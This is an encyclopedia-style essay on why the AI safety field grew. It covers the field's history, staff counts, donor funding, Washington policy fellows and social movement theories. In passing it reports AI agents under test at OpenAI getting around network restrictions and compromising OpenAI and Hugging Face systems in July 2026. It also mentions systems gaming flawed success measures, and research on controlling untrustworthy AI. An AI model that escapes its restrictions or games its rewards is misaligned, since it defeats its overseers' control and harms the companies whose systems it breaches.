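# Social movement theory and the rise of AI safety

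## AI safety's growth and the dispute over what caused it

AI safety means the people and organisations working to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through research, policy work or campaigning. The harms they worry about range from AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks to human extinction caused by systems nobody can control. In 2000 the field consisted of one small institute and some mailing lists. By 2025 it employed about 1,100 people, and in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were publicly making its case.

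Social movement theory, a part of sociology and political science, explains how people come to act together for a cause and why some causes gain members, money and influence while others stay obscure. Related research deals with how experts come to influence government policy. Both are relevant to AI safety because its participants and critics disagree sharply about why it grew.

They also disagree about what AI safety includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a conception limited to catastrophic harms, which is as old as the phrase "AI safety", with one that includes other harms from AI systems, and favours the broader one. The dispute over growth concerns the narrower sense, because it refers to a particular group of people with common donors and a common reading list. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, separate this group from the AI ethics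 community, which concentrates on bias, transparency and power, though they concede that the division oversimplifies many individuals.

### From mailing lists to calls for a slower pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up AI development. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, until 2005, when its staff came to believe that such a system might harm or even wipe out humanity. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Also in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival in general. Members of the two groups argued on mailing lists for years, and much of what they worked out went into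 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the concern to a wider public.

Two communities overlapped with these institutes. The rationalists gathered on LessWrong, a shared blog built around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, is a movement for giving money and time where they do the most good. The law professor Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. These circles also had ties to the AI industry from the start. DeepMind set out in 2010 to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, his own institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

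Large donors began funding AI safety in 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, and helped to found OpenAI, then also a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, opened a programme on AI risk and soon became the field's main funder. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a philosophical worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on, such as systems that earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in how their designers measure success. Amodei later left OpenAI to start a competitor, Anthropic.

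OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the general public took an interest in AI. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google, and the chief executives of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments set up institutes to test advanced models.

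The field then lost ground. It had already lost a large grant-making fund in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and a month later OpenAI dissolved its team working on how to control superhuman systems. In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. That June an analyst at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that resistance to AI remained scattered and local, with nothing like the climate movement's reach.

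The mood changed in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and industry leaders began calling for slower development. Ruwitch and Martínez's *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (2026) reports those calls alongside the run of incidents and the resignation. The industry divided over the idea within days, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI's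 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

Street protest did not keep pace with any of this. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026 to demand a pause. In November, after the incidents, the resignation and the executives' first warnings, Yeni Şafak reported that a march drew "hundreds".

### How many people

The headcounts for 2022 and 2025 come from one author, who published the later one on LessWrong as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The author estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, mostly policy and advocacy, in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) The author listed every known organisation, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and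 made what they called an intuitive guess.

The field probably about doubled between 2022 and 2025. The author's fitted growth rates are about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. Working back from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 340 technical staff and 230 others in 2022. The raw counts nearly tripled, but the 2025 list covered more organisations than the 2022 list.

The estimates for earlier years are even less reliable. The 2025 model gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety staff in 2010, the year the company began. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on extinction risk from AI, against about 50 in the model, and the author agreed that the model overestimated. Another reader, who noticed that each revision raised the historical figures, suggested that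 the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a cruder independent guess of a similar order, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Because the curve assumes that each organisation has always been its current size, it tracks when organisations opened, weighted by that size. If a group founded in 2016 hired most of its staff in the months after ChatGPT, the curve puts all of them in 2016. The figures do not include the dates people joined, which are needed to tell whether they joined because of a book, a grant or a product launch.

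### Ideas, money or progress in AI

The ideas claim holds that AI safety grew because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others persuaded readers that advanced AI could be disastrous, and some of those readers changed careers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins the field's history with those two thinkers and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on its course. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, went further in an interview with AFP at an effective altruism conference, saying that "without those pioneers... nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The arguments certainly came before the growth, but they circulated for a decade or more while the field stayed tiny, so the claim needs some explanation of the delay.

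One explanation for the field's growth is that donors built it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a pipeline of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the field, write that the importance of Open Philanthropy's funding is hard to overstate. Critics go further. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in The Stanford Review, a partisan student paper, treats the events of 2026 as the work of a funded network. The article cites past jobs, political donations and shared funders. These are decent evidence that people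 with ties to the same donors were in position to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they don't show that the donors' money explains why lawmakers and the public cared.

The capability claim is that worry about AI spread when systems became good enough to make it credible. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI systems into use, although it too traces the intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, pointed out that the executives' November warnings came four years to the day after ChatGPT's release. The field's early history is hard to explain this way, because two institutes were already at work in 2005, when nothing AI could do would have alarmed a casual observer.

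The timing of the field's growth does not by itself show what caused it. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In the autumn of 2026, Soares planned a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress, and about six came, one after another, to ask how much time was left and what to do. Mowshowitz also reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, had won over Representative Greg Casar before the Hugging Face incident.

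A chart of such meetings would rise sharply after July 2026, and all three claims would explain the rise. Casar had read the book, donors had kept MIRI open for over two decades so there was somebody to meet, and AI agents had just broken into a real company. The timing therefore can't show which cause was responsible. To tell the causes apart, one would have to compare cases where they occur separately, such as lawmakers who had read the book with those who had not, or the response to this incident with the response to a similar one in a country where no funded group was ready to explain it.

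Such comparisons are hard to find because each cause contributes to the others. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety grants depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, so progress in AI brings money to AI safety. Money from safety donors may also have sped up AI progress. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and critics inside the field complain that the grant accelerated the technology they fear; its defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere. Funding also depends on ideas, since donors must find the arguments convincing before they pay to spread them.

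### What a theory has to explain

Growth covers at least three outcomes, and a theory of the field's rise should account for each. Recruitment covers how many people enter AI safety work or campaigning and who they are. Funding covers how much money reaches the field, where it comes from, and what donors spend it on. Policy access means getting a hearing from officials through meetings, advisory roles, places at summits, or government bodies with a remit close to the field's own. Access is less than influence, since officials can listen without acting.

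The three do not always move together. Headcount rose between 2022 and 2025, but towards the end of that period two governments took "safety" out of the names of their institutes. A single cause pushing everything upward would not produce that pattern, and a theory that explains recruitment well may not explain policy at all.

A theory fits, in the sense that matters for this dispute, if it predicts who joins, when and with what effect, and if some record that might have turned up would contradict it. Everyone is writing after the events, so "predicts" means that the pattern follows from the theory without adjustments made to match the known result. The same standard applies to the three everyday claims:

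| Claim | Who should join, and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | People who met the arguments, soon after they met them, even in years of weak AI and scarce grants | Readers who agreed for years and joined only when a salary or a striking product appeared |
| Money | People within reach of funded organisations, after the grants | Unfunded groups growing as fast as funded ones |
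| Capability progress | People of many backgrounds, soon after a striking release or incident | No rise after such events, or a rise only where organisers and grants were already in place |

The collapse of FTX is a poor test of the claim that money drove the field's growth. The field lost a big donor overnight and was still larger in 2025 than in 2022, but Open Philanthropy kept funding it. The case shows that the field could survive the loss of one rich backer, but not what would happen without any.

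*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits modern research on movements, particularly that of the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, with showing that ideas, organisational resources and political opportunities jointly shape whether people mobilise. This is very likely true of AI safety, but it would fit any history the field could have had unless someone specifies which factor came first, how much each contributed and to which outcome.

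Few scholars have tried to explain AI safety's growth, and Campos and Schiff note the relative lack of scholarly attention to the people they describe. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied one theory of expert influence to AI researchers before ChatGPT existed. The main empirical study is an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who followed the field's forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) relies on that ethnography for its empirical evidence on the sociology of the field. The classic theories of social movements rest on decades of research into other movements. Scholars who apply them to AI safety are mostly arguing that the field resembles the cases the theorists studied, which is far from a settled finding.

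## Social movement, scientific field or elite lobby

Theories of social movements can explain AI safety's growth only to the extent that AI safety is a social movement, which is not obvious. Its legal advocates call it a movement, but over half of the people it employs do technical research, and reporters have found something in Washington that looks much like a lobby. The labels also imply approval or disapproval. "Lobby" tends to imply disapproval, while Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, complained that people tend to call any popular cause they approve of a social movement.

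### What each label requires

In *The concept of social movement*, Diani (1992) compared the definitions of rival schools of sociology and argued that they shared a core. From it he defined a social movement as a network of informal interactions between individuals, groups or organisations that are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity, a sense of "we" that outsiders also recognise. Protest is not necessary, because some movements try to change culture or private life. No single organisation is a movement, though even a bureaucratic interest group can belong to one. A coalition of convenience does not count, because its members feel no tie that outlasts the campaign.

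Tilly's test is stricter. He defines the social movement as a particular way of doing politics that took shape in Western Europe and North America after 1750. It combines a sustained public campaign of claims on some authority, a familiar set of methods (marches, petitions, public meetings, pamphlets, statements to the press), and displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. He also thought it was a mistake to equate a movement with the networks and organisations behind its campaign, as Diani's definition comes close to doing.

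The two definitions give different answers about AI safety's first two decades. The early mailing lists and LessWrong nearly meet Diani's definition, because they had informal ties and a strong identity. It is less clear that they were engaged in a conflict. Most academics dismissed them, which might count as a cultural conflict, but they were hardly at odds with AI developers, since Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor. By Tilly's definition, there was no movement until people began making sustained public demands. The open letter and the extinction statement of 2023 would not be enough by themselves, because he excludes one-off petitions and declarations. The protests since then probably do amount to a campaign, though it is stronger on worthiness than on numbers. It has famous signatories, but the London marches of 2026 drew a few hundred people.

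A workable definition that combines the two is that a social movement is a sustained collective effort against opponents to bring about or resist change, by people who share an identity and are linked by informal networks.

A scientific field has outlets in which researchers check one another's work, a way to train newcomers, and recognition from neighbouring disciplines in the form of jobs, students and citations. AI safety does well on training. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. (Transformer, an online publication, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Recognition came late. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal,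 told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened the suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion, though she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic".

Whether strangers check the work is a better test of a scientific field than journal publication, because machine learning as a whole has largely left journals for conferences and preprints. Much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, which admits authors only once existing members trust them. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent methods already in the literature. In 2023, Krueger reported asking safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places.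 One common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which fits a circle of colleagues better than a scientific field.

Critics of AI safety use "lobby" to mean a small group that uses money from a few sources to pay for access to officials, in pursuit of particular policies. Such a group can act in good faith. Tilly noted that groups with resources, connections and prestige have mostly won political rights by dealing directly with governments, without the trouble of organizing a movement.

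### How AI safety entered machine learning

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), by the American sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, describes a stage between an informal network and an established field. At this stage, a movement is a collective effort to win acceptance for a research programme that established scholars resist. Without that resistance, the work is ordinary research. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the article, members risk their reputations, whereas members of some political movements risk prison, and the public may never notice the movement's aims. AI safety shares the low personal risks, but preventing human extinction is not a narrow academic aim.

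Frickel and Gross offered four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the dominant ideas of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as jobs, research money, data and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when its members have sustained contact with potential recruits, for instance in laboratories, departments and conferences.
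4. Its success depends on framing its ideas to suit the concerns of people already in the discipline.

People building AI safety knew the theory. Muehlhauser (2014) went through the four propositions with Frickel in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview he published while running MIRI. Frickel described the theory as something like a still-developing recipe for collective action by experts. The interview does not show that anybody followed the recipe, but because people in AI safety knew the theory, a good fit between it and the field's later history could be partly deliberate.

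Frickel and Gross's proposition that movements emerge from the complaints of high-status scholars fits the beginnings of AI safety poorly. Yudkowsky held no university post and Bostrom was a philosopher. Campos and Schiff record that critics faulted both men's institutes because only a minority of members had a background in technical AI research. Eminent computer scientists came later. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, endorsed public warnings in 2023. The proposition would fit better if the movement's emergence were dated to its arrival in machine learning, around 2015. But Frickel and Gross reason that senior scholars lead because their careers can withstand the risk, whereas AI safety's founders had no careers in the discipline to damage.

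The meeting places are easier to identify. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico, along with people who had spent years worrying about advanced AI. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which many leading researchers signed, and Musk's $10 million gift soon followed. The institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which produced 23 principles covering research funding, the avoidance of an arms race and precautions for superintelligence. But conferences last only a few days, and the theory requires sustained contact. The contact was also reaching students but not their professors. Krueger remembers a period when students wanted to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and their professors told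 them it was a waste of time.

AI safety got its money and jobs from Open Philanthropy, non-profits, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind rather than from universities. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross expected that a movement's members would eventually need secure academic posts. AI safety grew for years with few such posts, which suggests that the theory assumed universities controlled research. In AI, universities were already losing that control because companies had the computers and the models.

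*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is close to a textbook case of framing ideas to suit a discipline. Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors wrote about accidents in ordinary machine-learning systems, with a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or avoid seeing a mess if its designers reward it for seeing none. The paper listed five such problems and suggested experiments on each. It mentioned disasters involving superintelligent agents mainly to argue that researchers did not need to invoke them, and that dwelling on them encouraged speculation. Campos and Schiff count this kind of research among the main reasons AI safety entered mainstream academia. According to Krueger, the framing also had a drawback, because the version of AI safety that entered the discipline left out the extinction risk, and researchers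 who did worry about extinction still hinted at it cautiously to see how colleagues would react.

Krueger also argues that other researchers took up alignment because it was useful, an explanation missing from the four propositions. In his account, large language models such as GPT-3 could do a great deal around 2020 but took special skill to use. Alignment methods based on reward modelling, in which a system learns from a second model trained to predict what people want, made them much easier to use, which was worth money. Within a few years most of the discipline accepted that there was an alignment problem but still denied that it threatened humanity. Krueger says that established researchers began coming to him with fears of extinction only in 2021 and 2022, when they were struck by how well the models worked.

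The dates support Krueger's account. The two conferences, *Concrete Problems* and Open Philanthropy's programme all came between 2015 and 2017, yet he remembers only slow, steady progress until 2020. If money, meeting places and good framing had been enough, one would expect the surge to have come earlier. However, Krueger is a single participant writing from memory, and under the propositions, these conditions only make success more likely. A defender of the theory could also count commercial usefulness as another resource, but an explanation that depends on being right about what companies will need is no longer purely social.

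Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) points out that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that help or hinder a movement, and say little about how a given institution or source of money changed what particular scholars did. Their theory therefore could not distinguish between two histories with the same conditions but different causes.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but insufficient, and that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them. On that view, the donors paid for places where researchers could hear the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rather than replacing those arguments. Krueger's account is compatible with this. Safety researchers, including Krueger, had worked on reward modelling before large language models created a demand for it. Money and ideas had made the method available, and progress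 in AI led the rest of the discipline to adopt it.

### The policy fellows

The case for calling AI safety an elite lobby rests heavily on one Politico article from October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. The three senators leading on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, and his fellow had come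 straight from OpenAI. This was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the fellows might help to write the rules for both companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy, and that licences would entrench the biggest companies. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the conflict-of-interest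 charge and added that Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that it was protecting its friends' companies, arguing that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those companies most. Several experts told Politico they doubted that argument. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) described its purpose as building a pipeline of public servants who understand technology, through placements of one or two years. The host offices said that the senators and their senior staff made the decisions. Senator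 Todd Young's office said that its fellow, who worked on biosecurity, had little to do with AI policy.

Nobody seriously disputed the payments, and the money came largely from one source. It remains unclear whether the donor got anything for it beyond a presence. The evidence on how fellows were selected is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also promised ideological diversity and said applicants did not need any particular worldview. Horizon later presented the programme without that language. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

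Paid placements are also common in Washington. Both sides pointed out that Congress lacks staff who understand technology, and Levine and Zwetsloot noted that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund fellows too. Horizon differs in having a dominant early donor with well-known views on the subject.

The fellows were a way to have people inside government, but the article's strongest example of lobbying involves Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's spokesman said Alstott wanted the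 document kept private because it was unfinished, and that no funder could influence the organisation's conclusions. Even so, Alstott privately took a specific policy to the people who draft laws, which is lobbying in the everyday sense of the word.

### An elite-led project

Campos and Schiff also describe AI safety as an elite-led project, but without the suspicion, and contrast it with the mass movements for the climate and animal welfare. Campaigners on those issues presented them early on as social problems. Extreme AI risk began as a technical problem that few members of the public had heard of, and this affected who took part, how the field raised money and how it sought influence. Its donors also have less evidence to guide them. An environmental group can count wildlife or measure carbon dioxide, while a foundation trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to rely on indirect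 signs that its grants are working. Campos and Schiff find the closest parallels in the open-source internet community and the nuclear safety community.

Their description fits the 2010s best, and they note that a growing part of the field turned to public activism after ChatGPT. It still fits much of 2026, when the warnings that changed the debate came from company heads and a resigning researcher. But an elite can lead a cause without being a lobby. Nuclear safety engineers are an elite, and regulators listen to them because of what they know.

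The best evidence of how participants see themselves comes from *Existential Advocacy* (2024), for which the law professor John Bliss interviewed 53 people and spent time inside the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of lawyers concerned with threats to humanity's survival, among which they rank AI first. His interviewees talk like members of a movement. One called it "the most inclusive movement" because it tries to preserve everything. Lawyers who work for social change usually speak for a marginalised community, but these lawyers speak for future generations, who, as another interviewee put it, don't get a say because there is no time travel.

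The advocates have nobody to instruct them, so they choose their own goals. They use formal procedures to select the goals and strategies with the greatest expected effect, and try to keep cognitive biases out of the choice. Bliss calls this approach the "priorities methodology". He considers it an innovation, but warns that it is in tension with mobilising a broader movement of lawyers and others. Members of an ordinary movement bring their own grievances, and a ranking that places most of those grievances low is unlikely to keep them involved. The study covers volunteers and gives one organisation special attention, so it is better evidence of how committed advocates reason than of how common that reasoning is.

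These lawyers belong to a movement by Diani's definition, since they have a network, a shared identity and a political cause. Tilly's definition requires them to make public claims, but much of their work is deciding which claims would be worth making.

### Four hard cases

Applying the criteria to individuals shows where they break down.

| Person | Movement (Diani) | Movement (Tilly) | Field | Lobby |
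|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at an AI company | If she identifies with the cause and others accept her | Only when she makes public demands | Yes | No |
| Funded congressional fellow | Depends on the fellow's beliefs | No | Sometimes, by training | Paid access, yes; policy aim, disputed |
| Protest volunteer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent blogger | Usually | Only as part of a campaign | If researchers use the work | No |

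Researchers at AI companies have the strongest claim to belong to a scientific field, but even that claim depends on their employers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, so other researchers may see only what the company clears. People in AI safety disagree about whether company researchers are part of the movement. Some think that OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks more seriously than their rivals do, while others regard the same companies as the main culprits. A researcher's status can also change suddenly, as Jacob Coxon's did when he left Anthropic.

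The congressional fellow is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on the fellow's beliefs, which nobody else can observe. Two fellows could receive the same salary from the same donor, one convinced that AI may end humanity and the other interested mainly in semiconductor policy. (The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing.) Only the fellow worried about extinction resembles a lobbyist, and if she came to her views long before Horizon hired her, she resembles a movement member who found a job.

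Yudkowsky spent years as an independent blogger. He had no journals or officials to work through, but alignment researchers still use concepts that he and his colleagues at MIRI promoted, such as "corrigibility", roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Neither Tilly's criteria for a social movement nor the criteria for a scientific field fit his work in that period well. Frickel and Gross's criteria for a scientific or intellectual movement do, except that they expect founders to have high status.

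Only the protest volunteer is a simple case.

The types can overlap because they concern different things. Diani's definition is about who is on the same side, Tilly's is about how people make demands, the criteria for a field are about who checks the work, and those for a lobby are about who pays to be heard. Luke Muehlhauser's career spans most of them. He ran MIRI when it was still on the fringe and studied how intellectual movements succeed. Politico reported that by 2023 he was in charge of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board.

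The types also fit different periods. Until about 2014, AI safety was a small network with a strong identity and few public demands. From 2015 it behaved like an intellectual movement inside machine learning, and it persuaded researchers there to accept its methods before they shared its fears. Donors were funding Washington think tanks by 2019 and the fellows by 2022, and a movement in Tilly's sense appeared only after ChatGPT. Each part continued after the next one started. The lobby is real, but it has the fewest people. The network that Politico described in 2023 consisted of more than a dozen fellows and some think-tank staff, while the whole field had about 1,100 people two years later.

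## Money and organisation: resource mobilization theory

Donors paid the congressional fellows' salaries, and without that money the Washington network that Politico described would have had few people in it. The American sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald built a general theory around this kind of dependence. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), they argued that the rise and fall of movements depends mainly on their money, labour and organisation, and much less on how discontented people are.

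### What McCarthy and Zald argued

Earlier theories mostly held that people protested because they suffered and came to share a belief about the cause. McCarthy and Zald objected that nearly every society has plenty of aggrieved people, most of whom never organise. The economist Mancur Olson had offered a reason in 1965. People benefit from cleaner air whether or not they campaigned for it, so a self-interested person leaves the campaigning to others. If discontent is common and most people have a reason to stay at home, discontent alone can't explain why people organise around one cause and not another. McCarthy and Zald thought it depended on whether somebody could provide resources such as wages, offices, lawyers and people's time.

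McCarthy and Zald borrowed their vocabulary from economics. They defined a social movement as merely a set of opinions in a population in favour of some change, a much looser definition than Diani's or Tilly's. A formal organisation that adopts those opinions as its goals and tries to achieve them is a social movement organisation. All the organisations with the same broad goal make up an "industry", and they compete for supporters' money and time as firms compete for customers. Because people usually pay for food and housing before causes, McCarthy and Zald expected movements in general to grow when the public or the rich had more to spare. They also expected more money to bring more organisations, and newcomers to a crowded industry to choose narrow goals to set themselves apart.

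McCarthy and Zald used the term "conscience constituents" for supporters who give resources to a movement without standing to gain personally, such as many of the white northerners who sent money to the civil rights movement. AI safety's donors are harder to classify. If advanced AI could kill everyone, a billionaire gains as much from preventing it as anyone else. But he would get that benefit whether or not he gave, and much of the field's moral case rests on future generations, who cannot fund the work themselves. In practice the donors behave like conscience constituents.

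A steady income also changes who does the work. In a 1973 essay, McCarthy and Zald described the professional movement organisation, which has full-time leaders, outside money and few or no members. It speaks for a constituency that mostly doesn't belong to it. Most institutes in the AI safety movement fit this description.

The theory's weak claim is that a cause needs resources, without which it stays a set of opinions. Its strong claim is that organisers can define, manipulate and even create grievances. McCarthy and Zald's example is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. Groups of pensioners formed only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had remarked that the elderly weren't complaining. A lobbying group set up by the trade unions then organised them. McCarthy and Zald granted that the pensioners needed money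 for medical care, so even their own example shows organisers turning an existing need into a public demand.

The weak claim is almost certainly true of AI safety, but it doesn't settle much. The strong claim is that donors or organisers produced a fear that would otherwise hardly exist. That would be hard to defend if people worried about AI before anyone paid them to, and if the donors gave because they already believed the arguments.

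### How much money there was

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, about eight times the $1.2 million or so that Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety that year. Open Philanthropy's spending rose to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a grant to OpenAI. It peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. These annual figures come from a 2026 tally of 323 events in the field's history.

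The tally's yearly totals for Open Philanthropy add up to about $305 million through 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives $336 million since 2014, or about 60% of the field's outside funding. The wiki is a weak source, and rates the quality of its own material on the foundation at 55 out of 100. The two totals are of the same order of magnitude, but both probably derive from the foundation's published grants.

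| Money | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 | One gift |
| Open Philanthropy | $305 million to $336 million | From 2014 or 2015 | Grants for AI safety |
| FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million | February to August 2022 | Grants to named AI safety recipients |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | 2020 to 2025 | Announced yearly totals |
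| British government's AI safety institute | About $159 million | From 2023 | Programme budgets, partly unspent |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36 million | Reported in 2026 | One grant |
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Everything it had to run on |

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By August it had granted $18.7 million to named recipients for AI safety, and perhaps $32 million for AI safety altogether. FTX collapsed in November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to give money back. One tally compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million that the fund reportedly pledged at its launch. The gap does not measure how much AI safety lost, because the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics.

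Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is an example of how an organisation could survive the collapse of FTX. It had received $6.6 million from the FTX fund in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year and $5.3 million in 2023.

Governments began funding the field in 2023 and, according to the tally, soon overtook philanthropists. The tally overstates government spending relative to philanthropy because it compares multi-year budgets with grants already paid. Canada's $36.5 million, for example, covers five years.

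Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year but has not published a total for AI safety. It did invite bids for $40 million of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest philanthropic source of AI safety funding, gave $34.9 million in 2025 and announced $20 million to $40 million for 2026. In September 2026, Stan reported that Coefficient Giving had granted $36 million to Redwood, which OpenAI had brought in to help investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

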